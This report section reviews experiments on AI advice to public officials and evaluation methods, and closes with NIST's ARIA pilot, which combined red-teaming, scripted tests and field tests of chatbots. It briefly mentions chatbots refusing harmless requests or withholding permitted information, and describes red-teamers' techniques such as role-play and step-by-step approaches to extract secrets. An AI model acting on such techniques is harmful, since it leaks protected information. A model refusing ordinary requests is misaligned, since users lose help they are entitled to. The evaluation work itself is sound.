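Few experiments are this large. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed ranged from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. The two staffed arms of the benefits experiment need 134 people even at 80% power.

### Uplift studies

An uplift study measures how much AI access changes what people achieve. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, says the comparison is with a "status quo", such as ordinary internet access. By this definition, the benefits experiment is an uplift study. But some organisations use the term more narrowly. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that Britain's AISI applies it to research on whether AI helps people with harmful tasks. Seven of the 16 studies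 in Paskov and colleagues' interviews dealt with misuse.

Government agencies may need both kinds. A tax office with a public chatbot could ask 100 volunteers to write false refund claims for a simulated system, with 50 using the chatbot and 50 using a search engine. If 12 of the chatbot users and 5 of the search engine users got past the system's checks, the uplift would be 14 percentage points. Uplift is negative when people do worse with AI than without it.

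Official advice on these studies is in draft. NIST announced the first public draft of a guide, SP 2400-801, on 24 November 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027, so an agency planning an experiment can still raise problems it has run into.

One problem researchers already know about is deciding what the comparison group may use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, points out that search engines increasingly include AI answers. Banning those answers gives a cleaner comparison, but with a way of working that may no longer exist. The benefits agency wants to know what the assistant would add to its current tools, so its comparison group should keep those tools.

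Participants assigned to work without AI may still use a chatbot on their own phones. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested giving participants restricted laptops and offering an "amnesty" after the study, in which people can admit to cheating without penalty so that the researchers can exclude their data.

The AI can also change during the study. One interviewee noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests, and the team no longer had access to the earlier version. An agency should ask its supplier to keep the version fixed until the experiment ends. If the supplier can't promise this, the agency should at least run all arms at the same time, so that an update doesn't affect only the arms that start later.

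*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which tried out a laboratory protocol on volunteers, concluded that formal significance tests make no sense for uplift studies. It argued that regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer, and that describing how AI changes what people do is more useful. This is reasonable for research on misuse, where an attacker has many possible routes and a study can cover only a few. The benefits agency, however, has to decide whether to launch and has set a numerical limit, so it needs numerical results. It should also record screens and interview caseworkers, because a signature does not show whether anyone read the draft.

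### Consent and the protection of claimants

An ethics board should review the experiment before it starts. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends telling participants that the study involves AI and that researchers will log their actions, then checking that they have understood. Caseworkers may find it hard to refuse their employer's request, so the agency should let them decline without their manager finding out, and keep individual scores out of staff appraisals. This also protects the results, since caseworkers who fear for their jobs will check every draft with unusual care.

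Planted errors require some deception. If the agency tells caseworkers that two of the 20 drafts are wrong, they will hunt for the errors. It can instead tell them that the assistant sometimes makes mistakes, without saying how many drafts are wrong. It should also give staff this warning in live use. The guidelines require an ethics board to approve any deception and researchers to explain it to participants afterwards.

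Claimants don't sign a consent form, so the agency should never plant errors in live cases. To get evidence from real claims, it can have one caseworker make the binding decision without AI and another make a non-binding decision on the same claim with AI. This doubles the work but protects claimants from the assistant's mistakes.

If an agency wants AI-assisted decisions to take effect, for example in a final pilot, a specialist should check every stoppage after the caseworker has signed it and before the letter goes out. This check also records what the caseworker missed, unlike the advance screening in the Home Office's asylum pilot. The agency should decide before the pilot starts how many wrongful stoppages would end it.

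### How experiments mislead

Without an AI-alone arm, an experiment can make useless human review look effective. Suppose caseworkers are wrong in 15% of cases without AI and 10.5% with it. The agency could correctly report that AI cut errors by 30% and conclude that caseworkers and AI work well together. It would not know that the AI alone was wrong in only 10% of cases, and that the caseworkers' review had slightly increased errors. Since this arm takes no caseworker time, there is little reason to omit it.

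If an experiment plants too few errors, overall accuracy can hide the difference between careful and careless staff. If 2% of drafts are wrong, a caseworker who signs everything unread gets 98% of the decisions right. A colleague who reads every file, catches half of the errors and wrongly rejects 1% of the correct drafts gets 98.02% right.

A short experiment can also mislead because staff may be enthusiastic about a new tool or suspicious of it, and they tend to work more carefully when someone is watching. If caseworkers sign 8% of the wrong drafts on the first day but 30% after two months, a one-day experiment would wrongly suggest that their checking is adequate. The agency can run a longer test during a phased launch by giving the assistant to its offices in random order, using those still waiting as the comparison group, and bringing caseworkers back for a second set of invented files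 after two months.

Satisfaction ratings can help predict whether staff will use the assistant, but they don't show whether its drafts lead to wrong decisions. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people who had fluent AI help felt they understood a great deal but learned the least.

An agency that measures many outcomes may also be tempted to report only those that turned out well. If it tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5% level, on average one will look significant even if the AI has no effect. The guidelines therefore call for researchers to name one main outcome before they start, and include a template for stating the result. The benefits agency could write its sentence in advance and leave only the numbers blank: "Among our caseworkers, access to the assistant changed the share of wrong decisions by __ percentage points, compared with working without it, over __ weeks."

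## What experiments on public officials and AI advice have found

Researchers have run experiments much like the one the hypothetical benefits agency needs. The older ones mostly tested risk scores, which a fixed formula calculates from a few facts about a person. Newer ones test language-model assistants with caseworkers, unemployment officials and judges. AI advice helped most where people did poorly on their own. But people often failed to notice wrong advice, and some lost much of the benefit of good advice by ignoring it.

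### Answering questions about benefit rules

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) studied what caseworkers do with wrong advice, which the benefits agency also wants to know. The 125 participants worked for non-profit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for government support, including the food benefit SNAP. They advise applicants but do not decide claims. Because they cover many programmes, they know each one less thoroughly than an official who handles only a few.

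Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A control group of 31 worked without AI, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers had fixed these suggestions in advance so that the chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53% for some caseworkers to 100% for others. This design shows the effects of advice across a range of quality, whereas a test of one real chatbot would soon have been out of date.

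| Share of suggestions that were right | Share of questions caseworkers got right |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Replacing a good chatbot with a nearly perfect one raised caseworkers' accuracy by only three points, which Gosciak and colleagues call the "AI underreliance plateau". On hard questions, caseworkers with a perfect chatbot got 65% right, compared with 22% in the control group. The caseworkers with the chatbot therefore rejected about a third of its correct suggestions on these questions.

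Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions. The control group got 75% of these right, but caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion got only 30%. If a wrong suggestion never led anyone to the right answer, it misled about 60% of the people who would have answered correctly on their own (45 out of every 75). The benefits agency assumes its staff will sign only one in ten of the drafts that wrongly stop a payment. The comparison is rough, because the 60% comes from only four questions and a claim file gives a caseworker more evidence to check a draft against. The difference is still a good reason to test the assumption before relying on it.

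Caseworkers could not tell how accurate their chatbot was. The correlation between its perceived and true accuracy was 0.04, which is close to zero. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and they agreed with a poor chatbot's suggestions about as often as with a good one's. Years of experience made little difference. The chatbot did not save time either. The typical question took 37 seconds with it and 38 without.

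The questions were harder than everyday work because the researchers chose topics on which state agencies often make errors. In other ways the test was easier than real use, since nobody had to work out what to ask the chatbot and experts had helped select clear suggestions. The real chatbot that inspired the study answered 85% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but 76% in a sample where it had to write its own answers. Caseworkers also have to keep using the tool, and use tended to decline during a 14-week live pilot in Los Angeles, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*.

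### Writing to claimants in Colorado

Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, worked with Colorado adjudicators who decide unemployment claims. These adjudicators often have to write to a claimant or a former employer to find out why a job ended. The researchers built an assistant that suggests topics and drafts the questions. They used a small open model that could run inside the state's secure computing environment, because the claim records had to stay there.

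Eight adjudicators worked through old claims for at least five weeks, alternating weeks with and without the assistant. Adjudicators differed so much that comparing two separate groups would have required far more people than the state could spare. The eight produced 788 drafts. Reviewers, mostly from the state's quality assurance team, then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim without knowing whether the adjudicators had used the assistant.

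The assistant saved an average of only four seconds per draft, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the reviewers did not clearly prefer the drafts written with it. Yet all eight adjudicators found it useful, and six said they would use it regularly, so an agency that had only asked its staff for their opinion would probably have bought it. Adjudicators said it helped them deal quickly with simple claims. On complex ones, editing the AI's draft used up the time it saved.

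Comparing the AI with past records instead of a control group would also have been misleading, because it would have credited the AI with an improvement that people could make on their own. In a small set of 90 comparisons, reviewers preferred the model's unedited questions 54% of the time and the questions the state had originally sent 31% of the time. But reviewers also preferred the questions from adjudicators who worked without AI in the trial to the original ones, by 56% to 26%. The state had picked the participants, so they may have been better than average. They may also have taken more care because they had no backlog to clear and knew that researchers were studying them.

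Adjudicators submitted only 22% of the AI's drafts unchanged and almost never discarded one completely. Reviewers clearly preferred the edited drafts to the unedited ones. Magesh and colleagues conclude that no evidence shows people relying on the AI too much or too little. However, the edits show only that adjudicators read the drafts. The researchers did not plant bad drafts, so the trial can't show how often adjudicators would have missed one. A poor question to a claimant also does less harm than a wrong decision.

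Two adjudicators said the assistant often helped them find topics they would have missed. Reviewers rated the drafts these two wrote without it below their colleagues', but the gap disappeared when they used it. The researchers suggest that such a tool could make decisions more consistent, especially when an agency has to hire many beginners in a crisis. That suggestion is worth testing, but the evidence so far comes from two people, who were grouped by their own survey answers.

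### Judges with a language-model assistant

A much larger trial took place in Pakistan's trial courts. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly divided 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judges, into three groups. Two of the groups received JudgeGPT, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models that searches about 129,000 rulings and statutes and cites the passages it finds:

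- 1,197 judges got JudgeGPT and six evening lectures on how to use it in their work.
- 180 judges got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law.
- 182 judges got only the general course.

The specific lectures greatly increased use of JudgeGPT. Judges given these lectures sent it about 212 prompts on average, compared with about 25 from judges given access and the general course. In a follow-up survey, judges given the specific lectures were also more likely than the control group to call themselves frequent users of generative AI, while access with the general course had no clear effect on this.

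The researchers also looked at whether courts resolved more cases. Official records count cases by district rather than by judge, so the researchers compared districts by the share of judges who had received JudgeGPT and the specific training in March 2024. A district with the median share, about 20%, resolved an estimated 1,848 (6.3%) more cases a year than it would have with no such judges.

This estimate passed several statistical checks, but it is surprisingly large. If all the extra cases came from the trained fifth of the judges, those judges must have resolved nearly a third more cases than before (6.3% divided by 20%). Yet judges with this training sent JudgeGPT only about five prompts a week. Either a few prompts saved a lot of work, or part of the increase had another cause. The records also cover only one year after the training began, so it is too early to know whether the gain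 lasts.

The researchers also could not tell whether the judges decided more cases correctly, because they had no answer key, so they used other signs of quality. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%. A language model also compared opinions that each judge had written before and after the training. It rated the later opinion higher in about 59% of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and specific training, and in 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers checked a sample and agreed with the model's choice 71% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (73%). Their check makes the measure more credible, although a language model may still rate writing higher when another language model has polished it.

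In nearly 60% of prompts in the chat logs, judges asked JudgeGPT for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided the outcome and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, judges asked for more substantial work, such as assessing the right decision, supplying the reasoning or writing an order with little input from them. The specific training led judges to use JudgeGPT more for summarising and improving text and less for open legal questions, which carry a greater risk of invented answers. Pakistan's Supreme Court has told judges to verify JudgeGPT's references, but the logs don't show how often they do.

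Some researchers test models without a judge. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), several models chose sentences closer to the judges' average than the judges did. The study uses that average as a minimum standard of accuracy. But a model that always gave a typical sentence would score well by this measure, even if it ignored the facts that make a case unusual.

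### Risk scores in the courtroom

Courts began with simpler tools than chatbots, such as the Public Safety Assessment, which uses an arrested person's age and criminal history to rate the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A second formula turns these ratings into a recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether someone must deposit money as bail or can go free on a signature. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first real-world field experiment of this kind, in which the judge saw the score and recommendation in a random selection of cases.

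Ben-Michael and colleagues later analysed 1,891 of these cases. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge could not see it, and in about 25% when the judge could. The advice therefore had some influence, but it did not make the judge's decisions measurably more accurate.

Mistakes are hard to count because once a judge demands bail, nobody can know what the person would have done without it. The random selection helps because it gave both groups of cases about the same share of people who would commit a new crime if released on a signature. If more people in one group went free and then committed crimes, the judge must have missed more of the risky cases there. Researchers can therefore estimate the difference in mistakes between the two groups, even though they can't calculate the error rate of either.

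The score never decided a case by itself, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how it would have performed. That range was still narrow enough to show that following the score alone would have led to unnecessary bail more often than the judge's decisions did. Meta's language model Llama 3, given the same facts as the score, was also harsher than the judge. The judge's decisions were clearly better than the score's if unnecessary bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who then commits a crime. For lower values, the data did not show which was better.

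These are interim results from one county, and the score is a simple formula. But the trial measured an official's real decisions, which laboratory studies cannot do. Its modest effect also matches Dyevre's review of the research, which concludes that AI aids have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

Online experiments had suggested that people would do worse than the score. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to predict defendants' behaviour from short descriptions. Even those who saw a risk score predicted less accurately than the score alone. They also used it unequally, raising their predictions for Black defendants and lowering them for white ones. The result in Wisconsin may have differed because judges have experience and can learn things in a hearing that the score leaves out, while the online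 participants had little to add to it.

Child welfare workers may also know things that a risk score leaves out. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How do human child welfare workers respond to machine generated risk scores*, found that workers rarely changed a decision to match the score. Workers objected that the score gave too much weight to a family's past and missed the context. They did not reject algorithms on principle, so a tool that addressed these objections might influence them more.

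### Stereotypes and discrimination

Officials who follow only some AI advice may be using good judgement, or they may be choosing the advice that fits a prejudice, which researchers call selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for selective adherence in experiments in the Netherlands. They also tested for automation bias by comparing advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert, and found that people followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert.

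In one of the experiments, people were more willing to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers did not find this pattern, known as selective adherence, when they repeated the test with civil servants. They suggest that a recent scandal had made Dutch civil servants more alert to such bias. The authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefits fraud, relying in part on a discriminatory algorithm. If the researchers are right, the result may not hold in other countries, or in the Netherlands after memories of the scandal fade. The OECD's *Future directions for BPA* still lists selective adherence among the risks for civil servants who use AI to design policy.

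The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight stops an AI system from discriminating. It had about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. Some received advice from a system that discriminated and others from one designed to be fair, and both groups were about equally likely to follow it. The participants worked in personnel departments and banks rather than government. But a benefits official may find discrimination even harder to notice, because a single file usually gives no sign of it. Detecting it requires comparing many decisions, which a caseworker who signs one draft at a time does not do.

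### Face matching

Officers who use live face recognition see the software's conclusion before they compare the faces themselves. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested how this affects human judgement. Volunteers rated how similar two faces were. Some pairs came with a label stating that a computer or a person had already judged them to show the same person or two different people.

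The labels shifted the ratings by about one step on the scale, whether the labels came from a computer or a person. They changed how much similarity volunteers needed to see before calling two faces a match, but did not make volunteers worse at telling faces apart. After a "same person" label, volunteers were more willing to accept a pair they might otherwise have rejected.

For the police, this matters most when the software is wrong. A false alert typically involves two people who look alike, and the alert makes the officer more likely to see a match. The volunteers were not police officers and worked from photographs, whereas an officer in the street can also ask for a name or a document. An agency could reduce the alert's influence by having a second officer compare the faces without being told the software's result, although there may not be time for this while a person is walking past.

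### Military planning

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, to see whether software could help staff plan operations. The second took place in Las Vegas in August. According to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*, the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than teams working without it.

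The Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, reported that two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, with accuracy on a par with people's. It also described a case in which 70% of the recommendations were valid, and said that one adjustment would have raised this above 90%. At 70%, about 90 of the 300 options for each problem would be unusable, and someone would have to find them, so generating options quickly is only useful if people can also check them quickly.

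The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts the enthusiastic official press release with an officer's more measured assessment at a conference a few days later. Hallucinations are details that a model invents, and a planner could easily miss one in a list of hundreds of plans.

Smith (2026) reported in *US, Allies Test AI-Enabled Human-Machine Teaming in Coalition Battle Management Sprint* that the third experiment, in September 2025, brought in operators from Canada and Britain. People took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and 48% of the plans were viable and tactically valid. The best software took less than a minute, and 97% of its plans met the same standard, according to the US Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

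The comparison favors the software in two ways. First, the 97% is for the best of several tools, while the 48% is for the human planners in general, and the best human team may have done much better. Second, Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) noted that the scenario involved several military services and was of a kind that Air Force training does not usually cover. Planners might do better on a familiar problem, although a real war could also present an unfamiliar one.

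These figures mostly compare people with machines, so they do not show how often a planner would approve one of the software's bad plans. The Air Force could measure this by planting bad plans among the good ones, as the benefits agency would do with its drafts.

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a military scenario, with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge were more prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make staff too trusting. But the participants were members of the public, and the researchers compared people who already differed in knowledge. To learn whether training itself has this effect,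 an armed force would have to randomly assign officers to different amounts of it.

### When people improved on the AI

Combining a person with an AI system does not reliably produce better decisions than using whichever of the two is better. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) discusses, found that on average the combination did worse. The experiments with officials and caseworkers give a more varied picture:

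| Study | Participants and work | Effect of AI on their work | People with AI compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gosciak and colleagues | 125 non-profit caseworkers, test questions | Correct answers rose from 49% to 70% on average | Much worse when the AI was nearly perfect |
| Magesh and colleagues | 8 unemployment adjudicators, old claims | No clear change in speed or quality | Better |
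| Mehmood and colleagues | 1,559 judges, live cases | Estimated 6.3% more cases resolved in a median district; accuracy unknown | Not tested |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues | Bail decisions in one county, 1,891 live cases | No clear change in accuracy | Fewer unnecessary bail decisions |

One explanation that fits most of these results is that overruling the AI helps only when the person is more likely than the AI to be right in that case. The Colorado adjudicators knew which questions would settle a claim, and a judge can learn things in a hearing that a score leaves out. The Los Angeles caseworkers got 22% of the hard questions right on their own, so rejecting a good chatbot's suggestion usually made their answers worse. The benefits agency's staff would need to know which drafts to doubt, and the Los Angeles caseworkers could not tell which suggestions to doubt.

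Experience did not solve the problem in Los Angeles. In Colorado, the AI may have had less to contribute because the participants were fairly experienced and already wrote good questions. The Central Bank of Ireland saw something similar when it tested generative AI on its own staff. Volunteers could say whether they preferred a task with documents or one with data, and the data task attracted many technical specialists. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) suggests this may be why people without AI did so well on it. An agency that tests an assistant on its keenest or most skilled staff may therefore underestimate how much it could help other staff.

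The effect of training is clearest in the Pakistani trial, where it changed how much judges used the tool and what they used it for, rather than whether they noticed its mistakes. A benefits agency could teach half of its caseworkers to check drafts, using real examples of the assistant's errors, and then compare how many planted errors each half catches.

It is also unclear whether explanations help. Gosciak and colleagues propose that chatbots quote the official policy word for word so that caseworkers can verify an answer, and they are now testing whether this improves accuracy. Quotations only help people who have time to read them, and 37% of participants in the study failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions closely.

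How the advice is presented also matters. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) compared three designs in an online experiment with 3,793 British and American adults. People saw AI advice automatically, had to click for it, or got advice that encouraged them to reflect. The experiment tested four common errors of judgement, such as continuing with a bad project because of the money already spent. AI could reduce these errors, but its effect depended on both the design and the type of error, so an agency can't assume that a design that reduces one error will reduce another.

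Feedback may be the most promising remedy. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* argues that experiments may underestimate people because they often give participants little chance to learn. People who see the correct answer after each case can learn when the AI is reliable and when their own judgement is better. In a benefits office, the correct answer may arrive months later, if a claimant appeals, and may never reach the caseworker who signed the decision. The agency could add a group to its experiment that is told the correct decision after every file. If these caseworkers sign fewer wrong drafts by the end of the day than colleagues who get no feedback, the agency has a reason to send appeal results back to the caseworkers who made the decisions.

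## The NIST pilot that combined red-teaming with tests on ordinary users

Red-team exercises and experiments with staff usually examine different systems, so nobody can tell whether the two methods would produce the same findings about a single system. In autumn 2024, NIST ran a pilot called ARIA 0.1 that put the same applications through several kinds of test. ARIA, short for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, is a research programme for measuring what happens when people use AI. Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025). All were chatbots built on language models.

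*The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) required every application to go through red-teaming and two other kinds of test. In *model testing*, a script sends the application fixed prompts and people judge the replies. In *field testing*, ordinary users pursue ordinary goals with the application in realistic conditions.

### Three harmless tasks

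Each application performed one or more of three tasks, which NIST chose as stand-ins for more serious risks:

| Task | What the application should do | Risk it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a television series without giving away the plot | People obtain private, secret or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | Suggest food that fits the user's diet, allergies and preferences | AI serves some groups of people worse than others |
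| Pathfinder | Give correct travel information, even if the user has a fact wrong | AI states falsehoods with confidence |

A television chatbot could break its guardrail by revealing an ending, but also by refusing to discuss a show's theme song.

NIST did not want to use real personal data in a test, and it could not reasonably ask the public to extract instructions for making a weapon. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues' *Draft NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), an early version of the plan, linked the spoiler task to information about dangerous biological materials. It reasoned that a test can remove the "what" of a risk and keep the "how", meaning the ways people try to get the information. People may invent a role or approach the subject in small steps whether they want a plot twist or a confidential address.

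NIST has used such substitutes for decades. Since 1996 it has tested software that recognises people by their voices on general recordings of telephone conversations, rather than in the banks and call centres that use it. Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) cite this as a precedent in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, but acknowledge that NIST still had to establish how well the ARIA tasks approximate the real risks.

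### The testers

Model testing was small. NIST (2025) lists 16 prompts: three about the TV series *Friends*, eight about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, and five about a trip to Baltimore. One is a request for a recipe that accounts for a nut allergy, and another is a question about how the best route changes for a friend in a wheelchair.

Red-teaming attracted far more people. Humane Intelligence opened an online event to any US resident aged 18 or over and recruited the CAMLIS testers from the highest scorers. Kennedy and colleagues report that 457 people enrolled to attack three language models. But *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that the published scores use questionnaires from only 51 red-teamers, so enrolment is a poor guide to the sample size.

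The same scores use questionnaires from 19 field testers. NIST planned to recruit these testers from federal government volunteers, who are not a cross-section of the public. It expected a full evaluation to have hundreds of red-teamers and thousands of field testers. The pilot also could not measure uplift, because its instructions gave every field tester an application to use and there was no comparison group planning meals or trips unaided.

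### One dialogue from session to score

Suppose a volunteer with a nut allergy tests the meal planner. She first chats with an application about any topic, to get used to it. Then she asks for three quick dinners and mentions her allergy. The screen looks the same for every application, so she doesn't know which one she is using. One of the suggested salads contains walnuts, but she overlooks them in the ingredients, thanks the chatbot and ends the session.

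She then fills in a questionnaire, rating the information on seven-point scales, for example from "inaccurate" to "accurate". She also states whether any of it conflicted with her dietary restrictions and how likely she is to prepare the meal. Because she missed the walnuts, she gives good ratings and reports no conflict.

Annotators then judge the dialogue against written criteria. NIST does not tell them whether it comes from a script, a red-teamer or a field tester, although they can often guess. They first decide whether the application broke its guardrail. Here it did, so under the design they then assess the quality of the content, the course of the conversation, and the chatbot's style and usefulness. If they had found no violation, they would have assessed only the chatbot's usefulness.

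Finally, NIST converts all answers to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher scores mean more risk. The volunteer's answer about her diet lowers the application's score, while the annotators' finding raises it. NIST had planned to study this gap between what people encounter and what they notice.

### Agreeing on what counts as a violation

Seven annotators produced 1,582 annotations on 508 dialogues. Of those annotations, 964 assessed risk, or nearly two per dialogue, and 391 assessed usefulness. The design called for a usefulness assessment of every dialogue, but at least 117 dialogues did not get one.

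Before calibration, annotators answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times when asked whether the application had violated its guardrail. In the other 223 risk assessments, their answer to an earlier question meant they skipped this one. They could not decide in 15% of the 741 assessments where they answered the question, even though the subjects were television, food and travel and they had reference material. Judging whether a chatbot had misstated a benefit rule would probably be harder.

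Calibration is meant to reduce these differences. In the design document, Schwartz and colleagues describe regular meetings where annotators discuss ambiguous cases, followed by a formal review where they try to reach consensus. If they can't, NIST keeps their separate answers instead of taking a majority vote. This preserves real disagreements, such as over whether an actor's departure from a series counts as a spoiler.

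The calibrated set contains 49 "yes" and 218 "no" answers. These 267 answers cover at most 267 of the 508 dialogues, so they cannot be treated as a correction of the earlier figures. A different mix of dialogues could explain a different share of violations. Neither set measures the rate that ordinary users would encounter, because both pool dialogues from all kinds of test, and red-teamers were trying to cause violations.

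### How the index combines the answers

NIST calls its scoring method the Contextual Robustness Index. The index has the structure of a tree, with individual answers at the bottom and an overall score at the top:

1. For each question, it combines the answers from all sessions of one kind of test.
2. It averages the annotators' question scores. It does the same for red-teamers' questionnaires, but takes the median, or middle value, for field testers' questionnaires.
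3. It averages the annotators' result with the testers' result. Model testing has only the annotators' result, because a script does not fill in questionnaires.
4. It takes the highest of the three test scores as the overall score.

NIST published three examples:

| Application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
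| Spoiler application | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Taking the highest score prevents a good result in one test from hiding a bad result in another, but it also lets the least reliable test determine the overall score. The meal planner's 6.30 comes entirely from model testing, and Greenberg and colleagues caution that the high scores behind it rest on small samples. If a question's score is based on ten yes-or-no judgements, changing one of them moves the score by a full point.

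The table should be read one row at a time. NIST warns against comparing the applications because each had a different model and task, and the scores have no margins of error. The travel planner may have the lowest overall score because it is a better application, because its task was easier, or by chance. To separate these explanations, NIST would have to give several applications the same task and collect enough dialogues to estimate the uncertainty.

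Even comparing results across testing methods takes care. The meal planner looked riskiest in model testing and safest in field testing, while the spoiler application showed the opposite pattern. An agency that used only one of these methods would have worried about a different product depending on which it chose. The reversal comes partly from the applications and partly from how the index works.

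### Why the tests disagreed

In model testing, annotators gave the meal planner a risk score of 9.00 for not working as claimed and 7.00 for failing to address the request. Field testers gave it only 1.67 for unhelpfulness. Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the application may perform poorly on single automated prompts, or the prompts may not resemble the way people plan meals.

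The prompts make the last two explanations plausible. One prompt reads "Hmmm … I was expecting some cheese in the ingredients", which makes no sense unless the application remembers an earlier recipe. A fixed script also cannot answer the application's questions. Amironesei's *The Role of Annotation in ARIA* gives a sample reply in which a meal planner asks about the number of people, their allergies and the time available. A person can answer and get a suitable recipe, but a script leaves the annotators with a reply that contains no meal.

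The spoiler application's high field-testing score mainly reflects testers finding it unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying, for which they gave it 5.00, the middle of the scale. They gave it 0.0, the lowest possible risk, for revealing spoilers. The application may have kept secrets partly by telling people too little. That is a failure, but a much less serious one than revealing the secret when the secret is somebody's address.

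Annotators rated the same field sessions less favourably than the testers did, giving them 3.26 for guardrail violations. The questionnaire covered only whether the application had revealed spoilers, while annotators also counted withholding permitted information as a violation. A viewer who hasn't seen a series may also fail to recognise a spoiler.

The finding that ordinary use was riskier than attack also depends on using the median rather than the mean. The field testers' five question scores for the spoiler application were 5.00, 5.00, 5.00, 1.67 and 0.0, which have a median of 5.00 but a mean of 3.33. With the mean, the application's field-testing score would fall from 4.29 to about 3.46, slightly below its red-teaming score of 3.55.

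The three tests also used different questions. Only five of the annotators' questions have published scores for all three: whether the application worked as claimed, addressed the request, kept to its guardrail, gave current information and satisfied the user. Averaging only these five gives a fairer comparison:

| Application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 3.04 | 2.13 |
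| Spoiler application | 2.29 | 3.74 | 2.88 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.41 | 2.84 |

On the shared questions, all three applications look riskier under attack than in ordinary use, as one would expect. Model testing is less consistent, giving the lowest risk for two applications and by far the highest for the third. The pilot therefore gives more reason to distrust model testing with a handful of fixed prompts than to think that red-teaming and field testing contradict each other. This reading is tentative because the recalculated scores also lack margins of error.

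Some questions may not measure the applications at all. Annotators' scores for low-value information were 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing, and 4.69 for all three applications in red-teaming. Chatbots that discuss travel, television and food are unlikely to be so alike, so the scores may reflect how annotators used the scale more than how the chatbots behaved. Under the design, annotators also answered this question only for dialogues in which they had already found a violation, so their answers can raise the red-teaming and field-testing scores without representing a typical conversation.

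An agency would learn more from the separate question scores than from the overall figure. Mark Przybocki, who heads NIST's information access division, similarly said that a single number is "often insufficient" to describe an AI system's performance. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* adds that later versions should let agencies adapt the scores to the risks they can tolerate. The benefits agency would need to do this, because no amount of helpfulness compensates for giving a claimant's address to a violent former partner. It might do better still to leave such failures out of any average and set a separate pass mark for them.

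### Whether spoilers can stand for secrets

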